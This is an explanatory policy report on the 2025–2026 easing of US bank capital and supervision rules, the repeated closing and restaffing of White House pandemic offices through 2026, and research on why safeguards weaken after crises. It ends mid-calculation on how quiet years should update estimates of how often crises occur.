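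The agencies expected the cost to be negligible because Tier 1 requirements would stay essentially unchanged, according to GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2026). Barr, who had stayed on the Fed's board as a governor, voted against the rule. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), he put the fall in requirements for the deposit-taking banks inside these companies at $219 billion, or 28%.

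Both descriptions can be right, because one refers to the parent company and the other to its bank subsidiary. At the parent, the risk-based rules usually require more capital than the leverage ratio, so loosening the ratio lowers the requirement by only 1.4%, or $13 billion. The bank subsidiary can pass much of its spare capital up to the parent, which can use it elsewhere in the group but can pay out only a little of it to shareholders.

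This matters if a parent would not send the money back in a crisis. Barr pointed out that SVB's parent did not rescue its bank. He also doubted the benefit for the Treasury market, because large banking groups trade Treasuries mainly through their securities dealers, while most of the relief goes to the bank. His first point is persuasive for depositors and the insurance fund, since capital inside the bank protects them most directly. The agencies' figure is the better guide to the strength of the whole group, at least while the risk-based rules stay unchanged.

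In 2014 regulators required the bank subsidiaries to exceed this ratio's general 3% minimum by three percentage points to count as "well capitalized". At most one of those three points remains. An older and simpler leverage test, which leaves out off-balance-sheet commitments, still requires 5% for the same status.

### The 2026 capital proposals

On March 19, 2026, the three agencies proposed to rewrite the risk-based rules. The table lists these proposals with the other rules in the Congressional Research Service's estimate. The dates of the final votes come from the voting record of the Federal Reserve (2026).

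| Rule | Main change | Banks affected | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced leverage ratio | Parent: from 5% to 3% plus half of a surcharge; bank subsidiary: from 6% to at most 4% | The eight largest | In force since April 1 |
| Community bank leverage ratio | From 9% to 8%, as proposed | Banks below $10 billion that choose this ratio | Final vote April 23 |
| Stress tests | Public comment on models and scenarios; results averaged over two years | Banks of $100 billion or more | Final vote September 29 |
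| Basel III re-proposal | One calculation of risk instead of two | Mainly banks of $700 billion or more | Proposed |
| Surcharge for the largest banks | Average falls from 2.7% to 2.3% | The eight largest | Proposed |
| Standardized approach | Lower risk weights; more large banks count unrealized losses | Most other banks | Proposed |

The Congressional Research Service estimated that required Tier 1 capital would fall by 5.6% to 7.9% if all six rules took effect as first written. Three had not taken effect by December 2026, so much of the reduction was still to come. According to EconoTimes, Bowman told Congress on December 1 that the Fed expected to finish the Basel and surcharge rules shortly, but gave no date.

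The Basel re-proposal alone would raise required capital for the largest banks by 1.6%, but combined with the other rules it would cut their requirement by 6%. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, valued the cut at $60 billion for the eight largest banks. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets would get the largest percentage cut, almost 8%. Barr also counted more than 20 material departures from the international standard that weaken it. For example, the US proposal drops the standard's limit on how far a bank can use its own models to reduce its capital requirement for trading losses.

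The change to the surcharge bears most directly on the 2008 crisis. Regulators add the surcharge because the failure of a very large bank would damage others. It depends partly on how much the bank relies on short-term borrowing from financial markets, which can disappear in days. The Fed meant this borrowing to account for about 20% of the scores that set the largest banks' surcharges, but it accounted for about 30% because the banks borrowed more in this way than the Fed had expected. The agencies propose to reduce its share to 20%.

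Barr concluded the opposite, that the danger was larger than the Fed had thought. He noted that such borrowing had grown from about 30% of the banks' risk-weighted assets in 2016 to 40% in 2024. He seems right on this point, because the original 20% was a forecast of how much banks would borrow, and an error in that forecast is a poor reason to lower the capital requirement for that risk.

Bowman argues that capital requirements should match risk more closely. In a March speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), she said that if banks need too much capital for ordinary mortgages and business loans, that lending moves to firms outside bank regulation. The reduction might encourage more lending, but banks could also use the money for dividends and share buybacks, as Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) noted.

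The Fed's board voted six to one for each proposal, with only Barr opposed. Philip Jefferson and Lisa Cook, whom President Biden had appointed, voted in favor, so the change of president does not fully explain the result. The banks kept asking for more, and in June they were making their last requests for changes to the trading and lending rules, according to The News International's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes amid* (2026).

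One part of the package would tighten the rules in response to SVB. Some banks with more than $100 billion in assets can now leave unrealized losses on available-for-sale bonds out of their capital, and this change would make them count those losses. With the package's other changes, these banks would still get a net cut of 5.6%. Barr supports the tightening, though it would not cover bonds that a bank intends to hold to maturity, where SVB had most of its losses.

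The Fed also plans to change which banks face the stricter rules. In June, *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that banks hoped regulators would tie the size thresholds to economic growth. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a fixed dollar threshold covers more banks every year even if they are no larger relative to the economy. If the economy grows by 5% a year in dollar terms, a $100 billion threshold set in 2018 would equal almost $150 billion in 2026. If regulators raised the threshold to match, a bank between those two figures could leave the stricter regime without becoming any safer.

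### The stress tests

The Fed still tests large banks every year or two, and the biggest passed again in June 2026, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*. But the 2026 results did not change how much capital any bank had to hold, because the Fed had decided in February to leave each bank's stress buffer, the part of its requirement that depends on the test, at the 2025 level until 2027. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that the Fed wanted to consider public comments on its models first. Barr (2026) objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels.

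The delay follows from a dispute over secrecy. The Fed used to keep the details of its models secret, and banks complained that their requirements changed unpredictably from year to year. Banking groups sued soon after the Fed announced in December 2024 that it would revise the program (American Banker, *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*). They wanted the scenarios to go through public comment. Under the final rules, the Fed will invite comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, and will average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

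When the Fed proposed the disclosures, the ABA Banking Journal reported Bowman's complaint that the tests had been opaque and volatile and gave banks no real means of appeal. Barr (2025) warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would game a test they could see in advance. A bank that knows which assets the model projects small losses for can buy more of them without becoming safer. Barr also expected the models to become harder to update.

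Both arguments have some merit. Outside experts might have objected to the falling interest rates in the Fed's severe scenario for 2022. But the people with the most time and money to comment on a bank's stress test work for banks. The model changes the Fed proposed in 2025 would also reduce the losses it projects, and therefore the capital it requires. That is separate from the case for openness, since the Fed could publish its models without making them more lenient.

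### How much of the capital gain survives

The agencies accept that capital may fall modestly but say it will stay substantially above its pre-crisis level, according to RegAlert's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). A rough calculation supports them. Before 2008, a US bank needed Tier 1 capital of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets, or 6% to count as well capitalized. The minimum is now 6%, plus a stress buffer of at least 2.5%. The eight largest banks must also meet the surcharge, which averages 2.7%, bringing their total requirement to about 11.2%.

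| Tier 1 capital required per $1,000 of risk-weighted assets | One of the eight largest banks |
|---|---|
| Before 2008 | $40 to $60 |
| Late 2025 | About $112 |
| If all six rules take effect | About $105 |

On these figures, nearly nine-tenths of the increase would remain. The true gain since 2008 is probably larger, because the old rules counted weaker kinds of funding as Tier 1 capital and gave low risk weights to some assets that proved dangerous. But the estimate is for the whole company, and the leverage rule has cut the separate requirement for its deposit-taking bank by much more.

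### Fewer supervisors

Supervision has shrunk faster than required capital. In October 2025, Bowman announced a plan to cut the Washington staff of the Fed's supervision division from nearly 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026. The division sets policy for the regional Reserve Banks and oversees their supervisory work. The Reserve Banks carry out most examinations, so the cut does not mean that the Fed has lost a third of its examiners.

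The Fed now also lets a large bank with one rating in the milder of two "deficient" grades count as well managed, according to Particle.news' *Fed Finalizes Overhaul of Large-Bank Ratings, Allowing One Deficient Mark*. Banks that don't count as well managed face limits on acquisitions and new activities. In September 2026 the agencies also let more community banks go 18 months between examinations, a change that Barr supported.

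Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, told Congress in December that his agency's changes for community banks, including those to capital and examinations, had freed an estimated $64 billion in capital, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed Capital, GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). That figure measures the benefit to banks. Any harm would appear later, as problems that examiners missed or found too late, so it is too early to judge the cuts by their results.

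### Plans for a failing giant

When Lehman Brothers was failing in 2008, the government had no good way to take it over, and its bankruptcy spread panic. In response, Dodd-Frank required large banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could fail without a rescue. It also let the Treasury secretary, on the recommendation of regulators, place a failing financial giant under the control of the FDIC, which would keep its essential parts running while shareholders and creditors took the losses.

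Resolution planning continues as a regular process. Regulators published feedback letters to banks in May 2026 and to another 15 banking organizations in September, and every Fed governor voted in favor both times. Fewer banks have had to file plans since the 2018 law, and the largest now file every two years instead of every year.

The winding-up power also remains in law. The House voted to repeal it in 2017, but the Senate did not, and in 2018 the Treasury recommended keeping it. No government has used it. In 2023 the FDIC handled SVB under the ordinary law for failed banks, so nobody knows how well the winding-up power would work on a firm many times larger.

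The 2025 leverage rule makes such a rescue somewhat harder, although the plans and the legal power for it are intact. Regulators expect losses to fall first on the parent company's shareholders and then on holders of its long-term debt, so that the bank it owns can stay open. Barr calculated that the rule cut the amount of such debt the largest banks must have by 16%, or $132 billion.

### The Council and its research office

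The Financial Stability Oversight Council brings the main financial regulators together under the Treasury secretary. Its strongest power is to place a large firm that is not a bank under Fed supervision. Congress included this power because the insurer AIG had needed a huge rescue in 2008. The council used it on four firms: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. A court overturned the MetLife decision in 2016, and the council released the other three by October 2018. It has not used the power on another firm since.

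The rules for using this power have changed with the presidency. The first Trump administration made it a last resort in 2019, and the Biden administration removed some of the hurdles in 2023 but did not name any firms. In December 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the council would pay more attention to whether regulation was holding back economic growth. The council still meets and reports on risks, but it is a much weaker check on large firms outside banking than it was in 2014.

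The Office of Financial Research supplies the council with data and analysis. It is funded by fees on large financial companies, but the first Trump administration still laid off about 40 of its staff in 2018. The office later recovered enough to adopt a rule in 2024 to collect daily data on a large part of the short-term lending market that regulators had been unable to see. It still exists in law, but it is uncertain how much of its capacity has survived since 2025.

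## What happened to the White House offices for pandemics?

Presidents of both parties have closed or emptied White House health-security offices. George W. Bush's staff did it in 2001, Barack Obama's in 2009, and Donald Trump's in 2018 and again in 2025. The first three offices existed because a president wanted them. Congress required the fourth, a pandemic office called OPPR, but it still lost its whole staff. The 2018 closing is the most disputed, because COVID-19 arrived less than two years later and former officials disagree about whether the office really closed.

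### Openings and closings before 2018

Kenneth Bernard, an epidemiologist and retired rear admiral, held the health post under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. He served on Clinton's National Security Council staff from August 1998 to January 2001, according to his biography at the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. In the March 2020 PBS NewsHour interview *Why U.S. national security community has never prioritized public health until now*, Bernard recalled that the incoming Bush administration abolished the office. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, the administration created a new office with five people and put him in charge.

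The new Obama administration closed that office in 2009, according to The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*, which cites the Washington Post. Bernard said the new team did not expect a big epidemic, but the H1N1 flu pandemic began that spring.

He blamed the habits of national security officials, who mostly work on defense, diplomacy and intelligence. Each new foreign policy chief decided that health was a matter for the health department and sent the office's work there. He pointed out that nobody would abolish the Council's Russia office because a new adviser had no interest in Russia. The officials had a point, since the health department has the doctors, the laboratories and the stockpile, but it can't settle some of the questions a serious outbreak raises, such as whether to restrict travel or send troops to help another country.

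| Years | White House office | What prompted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | Health post on the National Security Council staff | Concern about bioterrorism | Bush administration abolished it |
| 2001–2009 | Biodefense office | September 11 attacks and anthrax letters | Obama administration closed it |
| 2016–2018 | Council directorate for global health security and biodefense | Ebola epidemic in West Africa | Trump administration merged it into another unit |
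| 2021–2025 | The same directorate, reopened | COVID-19 | Staff left; its head resigned in July 2025 |
| 2023–2025 | OPPR, under a 2022 statute | COVID-19 | Staff left by the end of June 2025; one official from July 2026 |

### The directorate that followed Ebola

The Obama administration responded slowly to Ebola in 2014. It announced in mid-September that it would send up to 3,000 troops to Liberia, and it appointed a White House coordinator only in October, after the disease had reached Dallas. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. In *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* (2018), J. Stephen Morrison, a health policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the National Security Council's directorate for global health security and biodefense directly to that mishandled response. Morrison dates the directorate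 to the fall of 2016, and its first head, Beth Cameron, also gives 2016, but Columbia Law School's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* gives 2014.

Cameron described the job in a March 2020 essay that the NZ Herald reprinted. Her team tracked outbreaks with federal agencies and alerted senior officials when one began to look unusual. Shortly before Trump took office, it was watching a deadly strain of bird flu in China, and before that a yellow fever outbreak in Angola that threatened the world's small vaccine supply. The team reported to a senior response coordinator on the Council's staff and to the president's national security and homeland security advisers. It could therefore take a problem to the top of the government in a day or two, without going up through a department.

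The directorate survived the change of president in 2017. Cameron, a civil servant, stayed until March to brief the new team. Her replacement was Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, who had run the government's malaria program under Bush and Obama. In April 2018 John Bolton became national security adviser and began to shrink the Council's staff. Ziemer's last day was May 8, the day the Democratic Republic of Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak.

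The Press Herald reported that week that two members of Ziemer's team had joined a unit that dealt with weapons of mass destruction, and that another official's position had moved to a unit for international organizations. Nobody replaced Ziemer. A spokesman said the administration would address global health "with the same resolve under the new structure". An official who would not be named acknowledged that the White House had lost some leadership but said it had kept the expertise.

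### Two accounts of the closing

In March 2020, Cameron wrote that she was sure the 2018 closure of the directorate had contributed to a sluggish response to the coronavirus, though she conceded that nobody could assess its full effect. When the virus appeared, she wrote, there was no clear structure led by the White House to oversee the response. She argued that her office would have pushed agencies to prepare for shortages of tests and protective equipment, and would have taken stalled decisions to senior officials before the delays did damage.

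Three days later Tim Morrison (not the CSIS analyst), who had run the merged unit for a year, replied to the critics in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* (2020). By his account, Bolton had combined three overlapping directorates, which covered arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health. The Council's staff had quadrupled since the Clinton years to nearly 400 people, and critics in both parties thought it was too large. Morrison told The Daily Signal that the merger also removed layers of reporting.

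Morrison's main evidence was the work of the unit's staff, who drafted the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018 and an order to modernize flu vaccines, and coordinated the American response to Ebola in Congo. He wrote that later cuts to the Council did not affect the biodefense staff.

Cameron and Morrison agree on most of the facts. Cameron accepted that biological experts remained in the White House, and Morrison did not claim that anyone had replaced Ziemer. The White House had lost a senior official who worked only on disease, and the unit's new head also had to think about nuclear weapons. Morrison considered this broader unit a gain because related experts now worked together. Moving one position to the international organizations unit fits his account less well, since it split a small team in two.

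J. Stephen Morrison's forecasts from June 2018 give a rough check on who was right. He feared that the biodefense strategy, already nine months late, would drift, but the merged unit finished it that year. His warning that nobody could tell which senior official would lead the response to a dangerous outbreak proved much more accurate.

Both former officials were defending their own records. Bernard's view may be more useful, because he had worked for both parties and had no part in the 2018 decision. He called the repeated closings a bipartisan failure. PBS NewsHour's *I didn't do it, Trump says of disbanding pandemics office* reports that when Trump was asked that March about disbanding the office, he called the question nasty and said the decision had not been his.

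### How the accounts fit early 2020

The clearest evidence for Tim Morrison's defense of the merger is that the merged unit did raise the alarm. The New York Times reported in April 2020 that the unit had received intelligence in early January predicting that the virus would spread to the United States. Within weeks, its staff were discussing options such as keeping Americans home from work. Trump avoided such measures until mid-March. A separate pandemic directorate might have argued for them more forcefully, but it could not have made the president agree.

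Cameron's argument is more persuasive on testing. The first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave unreliable results in most state laboratories in early February. Hospital and university laboratories could have filled some of the gap, but they needed emergency authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their own tests, and the FDA did not relax that rule until February 29. Each agency was following its own procedures, and together those procedures left the country barely able to test. A senior official who worked only on pandemics might have noticed this within days and forced a decision.

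The administration had a coronavirus task force from late January, led first by the health secretary and from late February by Vice President Mike Pence. In March the president's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, assembled another team. A timeline from CEPR (2020), a left-leaning research group, describes members who often did not know what the others were doing. Even if that overstates the confusion, the White House was working out who was in charge after the virus had begun to spread. Taiwan, by comparison, activated a command center on January 20 under a law it had written after an earlier epidemic.

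A 2019 exercise had already exposed this weakness. From January to August, the health department rehearsed for an imaginary flu pandemic that killed 586,000 Americans and put 7.7 million in the hospital. According to KFF Health News' *Government Pandemic Simulations Over Past Year Highlighted U.S. Vulnerabilities*, a draft report that October described the federal government as underfunded, unprepared and uncoordinated. This is evidence against the claim that coordination was good after the merger, but without a comparable exercise from 2016 or 2017, it can't show that the merger made coordination worse.

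Outside experts had not given much weight to the loss of the directorate either. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, where Cameron then worked, helped publish an index that ranked the United States first among 195 countries for its ability to handle an epidemic. The next month, however, a CSIS commission urged the White House to restore the directorate.

The dispute over the playbook is similar. In 2016 Cameron and her colleagues wrote a guide of about 70 pages for officials facing a new disease. In PBS's *Why Was the Government Pandemic Playbook Left on the Shelf?* (2020), she explains that they wanted it to prompt questions at all levels of government, for example about protective equipment at different stages of an outbreak. When Politico revealed the document in March 2020, an administration official called it dated and said newer policies had replaced it.

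If officials had followed the playbook, they would have asked about masks in January, when manufacturers still had time to expand production. The national stockpile would still have been short of masks, because the government had run down the supply during the 2009 flu pandemic and never properly replaced it. The shortage lasted for as long as Cameron's directorate existed, so having the office did not guarantee a fix for a problem that needed money from Congress.

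Bernard thought the government could have begun many of its preparations a month or six weeks earlier. Closing the directorate probably accounts for only part of that delay, most likely some lost time on testing and supplies in February. The larger part came from the president, who did not want to act even though the remaining unit had given his White House enough warning.

### Congress creates an office

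President Biden brought Cameron back in January 2021 to run the reopened directorate. Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, wrote the 2022 bill that created OPPR. Murray later said they had meant the office to be separate from the National Security Council and answerable to Congress.

The law required OPPR to advise the president on pandemics and coordinate federal preparation and response. HSToday reported that the office's remit also covered unknown biological threats and pathogens that could seriously disrupt public health without causing a pandemic. When the White House opened the office in July 2023, it said the law required a report to Congress on preparedness every two years and a longer-range outlook every five. Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general, became the first director that August. At first OPPR handled domestic threats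 and the Council's directorate handled global ones.

Congress had created the office without a budget. Friedrichs told Goodman, who reported on the office for CNN in early 2025, that this was one of the real challenges. His staff estimated that doing everything the law required would cost about $6.8 million a year. Congress later added some money to the budget of the president's executive office but didn't reserve it for OPPR. It never passed the full sum because it kept funding the government through stopgap measures. OPPR operated on about $2 million in 2024, according to TIME.

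The office borrowed staff from other agencies, which kept paying their salaries. This saved the office money and brought in people who already knew the CDC or the Department of Agriculture from the inside. But they all had another job to go back to, and many of their assignments had an end date.

OPPR's main test was bird flu. After scientists found the H5N1 virus in American dairy cattle in March 2024, Friedrichs held a daily call with the CDC, the Department of Agriculture, the FDA and other agencies. The calls dropped to weekly by the end of the Biden administration as the response settled down. Friedrichs thought they mattered because everyone worked from the same facts and understood why decisions were made. The office also worked with states on testing milk, and with the drug company Moderna on a vaccine in case the virus began to spread between people.

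Friedrichs told Goodman that the office spent $2.8 billion on measures that included milk testing and compensation for farmers. Given the size of OPPR's own budget, nearly all of that money must have come through other agencies. If OPPR's advice did decide where the money went, the office looks more useful than you would expect from the size of its staff.

It is harder to say whether OPPR handled bird flu well. By January 2025 at least 66 Americans had caught the virus and one had died. It had not begun to spread between people, but that may have been luck. The Department of Agriculture did not order national milk testing until December 2024, about nine months after the first herds were infected, and many scientists thought the response was too slow. The calls could bring the agencies together, but OPPR had little power to make a department act faster.

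The office also wrote a new guide, the Playbook for Biological Incident Response, which drew on lessons from earlier emergencies and set out how agencies should work together. Friedrichs hoped future administrations would have the plans in place from the start.

### How the office emptied

In April 2024, Trump told TIME that the office was "a way of giving out pork" and that he would probably disband it. He thought the country had learned a lot from COVID-19 and could mobilize when it needed to. He had abolished the directorate on his own in 2018, but the statute prevented him from doing the same to the office.

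On January 20, 2025, the office's director and deputy director left because they were political appointees, and several of its 14 career staff went back to their home agencies. Some of these departures would have happened under any new president, but the new administration did not replace the people who left.

Goodman's sources expected that only one person would remain within weeks of the inauguration. This is consistent with the count of six inherited staff if most of them left early. By then the White House had removed OPPR's pages from its website, and one former official told Goodman that the office existed "in name only".

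The government kept working on bird flu, but its aims changed. Lowering the price of eggs became a leading goal, and the Department of Agriculture announced a $1 billion plan in February. Agencies still met about twice a month, but the health department stopped its regular news briefings on the virus. OPPR had gathered specialists to start a rapid response if the virus changed, but they had dispersed.

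### Did Gerald Parker ever run the office?

In early 2025 several outlets, including Daily Intake, reported that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker, a veterinarian with long experience in government biodefense, to direct OPPR. NOTUS still described him as the office's appointed leader in July 2026.

Parker almost certainly never became OPPR's director. One of the office's former leaders wrote in Think Global Health that the appointment never happened and that Parker became the National Security Council's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response instead. Goodman also used that title for him in 2025. The White House never announced his appointment, which helps explain the mistake. An executive order of January 20 had also given OPPR's director a seat on the Council, so a reader who knew Parker worked there could easily have taken him for the director.

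Parker did part of the work. He attended meetings on bird flu and had a small team left over from the Biden years. Friedrichs said he never got a chance to hand over OPPR's work to Parker. Raj Panjabi, who had led the Council's directorate under Biden, saw some advantages in the new arrangement, since the Council has a strong process for making policy and access to a more useful computer system. He also liked that one person was now responsible.

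Murray objected that Trump had in effect moved a statutory office into the Council. This mattered in practice because the public can request OPPR's records, but the law shields the Council's from disclosure. When Parker resigned in July 2025, OPPR was already empty, so the White House had no senior official whose main job was pandemics.

### The outbreaks of 2026

The vacancy lasted about a year. In that time the country had a record measles outbreak, and hantavirus spread on a cruise ship. KFF's *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?* (2026) described a major Ebola outbreak under way in Congo in May 2026. By July it was on course to become the largest ever recorded.

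The administration began to restaff early that month. It put Sara Brenner in charge of OPPR and brought Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, back to the National Security Council. Former officials told NOTUS that both were well qualified. Brenner worked on testing and data in the federal COVID-19 response from 2020 to 2023, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). She has also questioned the value of COVID-19 vaccines. One of the former officials thought the White House wanted someone it could trust to lead OPPR.

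The White House said that its councils for national security, homeland security and domestic policy shared the work, and that Brenner had come to assist with several outbreaks at once. In the same statement, it criticized the Biden administration's approach to COVID-19 as one of long lockdowns and vaccine mandates. The administration therefore objects to its predecessor's pandemic response as well as to the office it inherited.

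Three councils may well have more people and more influence than OPPR had. But the arrangement does not identify who decides when they disagree. One former official told NOTUS that agencies sometimes need someone to break a tie and say who is in charge, which was also Cameron's complaint about 2020.

Results so far are mixed. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that the United States had funded the Ebola response at least as fast as in earlier outbreaks, so the empty pandemic office evidently did not prevent quick funding. KFF also found that it was unknown how the administration's changes since 2025, including the closure of the foreign aid agency USAID, had affected the response. Those changes were much larger than the loss of OPPR, so it would be very hard to isolate the effect of that one small office.

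*How Trump's America First policy hit the Ebola response in Congo* (2026) describes how Patrick LaRochelle, an American doctor, realized in May 2026 that he had been exposed to the virus and expected the government to rush him home, as it had in 2018. It did not, even though at least three of the country's 13 specialized treatment centers had agreed to take him and an infected colleague. J. Stephen Morrison had predicted in 2018 that without the directorate, no senior official near Trump would argue on health grounds for letting health workers travel normally during an outbreak. In May 2026, OPPR had no one to make that argument, though an adviser might have made it and lost.

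It is also unclear which plan officials are using. OPPR's staff passed their playbook to the National Security Council as the office emptied. One former official told NOTUS that the administration had probably taken it out again, but the official didn't know how closely anyone was following it. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group that often sues the Trump administration, noted reports that officials had departed from earlier playbooks. In July, it asked OPPR and the health department for the documents now in use.

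Brenner may no longer work at OPPR, which would mean the office is empty again. KFF's tracker listed her as its director on November 10, about three weeks before her appointment to the FDA. An acting FDA head can typically serve for about seven months, according to ABC News. CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* does not mention OPPR, and by December 5 the White House had not publicly named a successor or said whether she would do both jobs.

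### What the statute changed

OPPR had a stronger legal basis than Ziemer's office, but it lost more of its people. In 2018 at least three of Ziemer's colleagues stayed in the White House after he left. By July 2025 both OPPR and the Council's directorate were empty. Congress had required the president to have OPPR, but it had not given the office a budget line or permanent staff, and it is doubtful that anyone could enforce the requirement in court.

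The statute probably made it easier to start again. The White House took almost three years, and a change of president, to restore the directorate it had broken up in 2018. It put someone back into OPPR after about one year, under the same president who had said he would probably disband it. The Ebola outbreak may explain the quicker return better than the law does, but the law ensured there was a vacant post to fill, which a senator could point to.

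The statute also changed how a president could get rid of the office. To do this in 2018, Bolton had to reorganize the Council's staff, and a spokesman had to defend the decision within days. In 2025 the White House could get the same result by not replacing people who left. It made no announcement and did not answer Goodman's questions about whether Parker had a budget or any staff.

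## Why do safeguards weaken once the danger has passed?

Researchers have offered several explanations. The public loses interest while industry keeps lobbying, good times make the danger look smaller, and some reforms never gain supporters who would defend them. Lobbying explains most of the weakening of the bank rules, though good times contributed. No industry lobbied against the pandemic offices, but they had few supporters outside government, so a new president's staff could drop them with little political opposition.

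### The public loses interest

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology". *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages. At first, most people ignore a problem. Then some event alarms them, and they become enthusiastic about solving the problem. In the third stage, they realize how much real progress would cost. In the fourth, their interest gradually declines, and in the last, the problem gets little attention even if nobody has solved it.

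The 1985 article tested this idea on US federal organizations and found that their activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern. The American pandemic offices fit this pattern, since presidents or Congress created most of them soon after an attack or an epidemic. Such an office will probably get less public attention for most of its life than it did at the start.

Fading attention makes a safeguard easier to weaken, but it doesn't fully explain decay, because someone still needs a reason to weaken the safeguard. Downs himself expected the institutions created during a burst of concern to persist and keep having some effect. People can also stop worrying about a problem and still want the government to deal with it. Resources for the Future, a research institute, reviewed a decade of polls on the environment and found that pollution had largely disappeared from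 the "biggest" problems people named, while support for environmental protection held up.

### The industry stays organized

In financial regulation, the industry often has a stronger reason to fight a rule than any member of the public has to defend it. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), by the Columbia law professor John Coffee, builds on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with a lot at stake usually organize better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs ten banks $100 million a year each and saves the public $2 billion a year. The public gains twice what the banks lose, but the saving comes to about $15 per American household, which is hardly enough to make people follow a debate about bank capital. Each bank, meanwhile, could spend millions on lobbying to remove the rule and still come out ahead.

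A crisis interrupts the industry's advantage for a while. The public is angry enough for ambitious politicians to organize it and pass a reform. When the anger fades, the industry regains its advantage. Regulators then implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually legislators cut it back. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

He thinks rules against system-wide risk are especially vulnerable. Pension funds and unions often speak for investors, but they may side with the banks here because stricter rules can reduce lending and jobs. Some housing and civil rights groups had a similar worry about the 2023 capital proposal.

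Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, applied the theory to the loosening of Dodd-Frank. The main reforms of the 1930s went largely unchanged for about half a century, but Dodd-Frank did so for a few years at most. He suggested that the 1929 crash had more vivid villains, and that the laws of the 1930s more closely matched what they had done. Few people have strong feelings about the exact size at which a bank should face stricter rules. Regulators also drafted detailed rules for Dodd-Frank's limits on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. Coffee accepted that some loosening was sensible. He thought the original $50 billion threshold was probably too low, and that the new $250 billion threshold might be too high.

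There is good evidence that the industry stayed organized. The political scientist Eric Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer note in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on Dodd-Frank in the first three months of 2011, when it was already law. They also note that regulators had missed 61% of the 280 rule-writing deadlines that had passed by September 2013. Lobbying wasn't the only cause of the delays, since Congress had also refused to increase the agencies' budgets by much.

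Coffee's theory explains what happened after 2023 less well. Public anger should have been at its height after SVB and other banks failed, yet the banking industry defeated the capital proposal that followed. One possible reason is that the government protected all of SVB's depositors, so most people lost nothing and had little to be angry about.

### Good times make the danger look smaller

In *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), Jihad Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, puts less weight on lobbying. The paper compares ten famous financial booms and crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing crash after 2008. In nearly all of them, governments loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash. Sweden in the 1990s fit the pattern least well. It had removed old banking restrictions, but its supervision did not weaken during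 the boom.

Dagher's explanation starts with optimism. If politicians and voters share investors' belief that a crash has become unlikely, a rule that restricts lending seems to do harm for little benefit, and even an honest politician would want to relax it. American survey data fit this account, because confidence in banks peaked near the height of both the dot-com boom and the housing boom, and fell sharply after the 2008 crisis. Dagher suggests that politicians may choose to move closer to bankers in good times, so the industry's influence partly results from the same optimism.

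Some of his other evidence is weaker. The number of staff at US financial regulators fell almost continuously from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, then rose after 2008. But agencies had hired many of the earlier staff to deal with the bank failures of the late 1980s, so some decline was natural. In Ireland, spending on the central bank's staff rose throughout the boom, even though the government openly favored light regulation.

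The study also covers only booms that ended in a crash. It is good evidence that loosening is common before a crisis, but poor evidence of how often loosening leads to one, because it leaves out any cases where governments loosened rules and no crash followed. Dagher took no position on how strict the rules should be, though he did connect his findings to the 2018 bank bill in a ProMarket article soon after the Senate vote.

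A later paper by Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022), also called *Regulatory Cycles*, presents a formal model in which elections make the cycle worse. In the model, competent politicians take more risk with regulation than they should because this helps voters tell them apart from incompetent ones.

Michael Barr, the Fed governor who voted against the recent loosening, said in a July 2025 speech that weakening the rules during a boom "lays the foundation for a subsequent bust", according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Warns of Booms and Busts Tied to Weakened Bank Rules* (2025). Supporters of the changes saw them as a welcome adjustment. The legal scholar Roberta Romano has argued that legislators write crisis laws in haste and make mistakes. If she is right, some later loosening corrects those mistakes.

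### What quiet years can teach

Growing confidence during good times can be reasonable. If crises happen at random, a long run without one is some evidence that they are rare. Suppose an observer initially expects one crisis every ten years, and holds this belief about as firmly as someone who has seen two crises in 20 years (a gamma prior with shape 2 and 20 years of exposure). Each quiet year adds one year of exposure and no crises, so after *t* quiet years the estimate is 2/(20 + *t*) crises a year.

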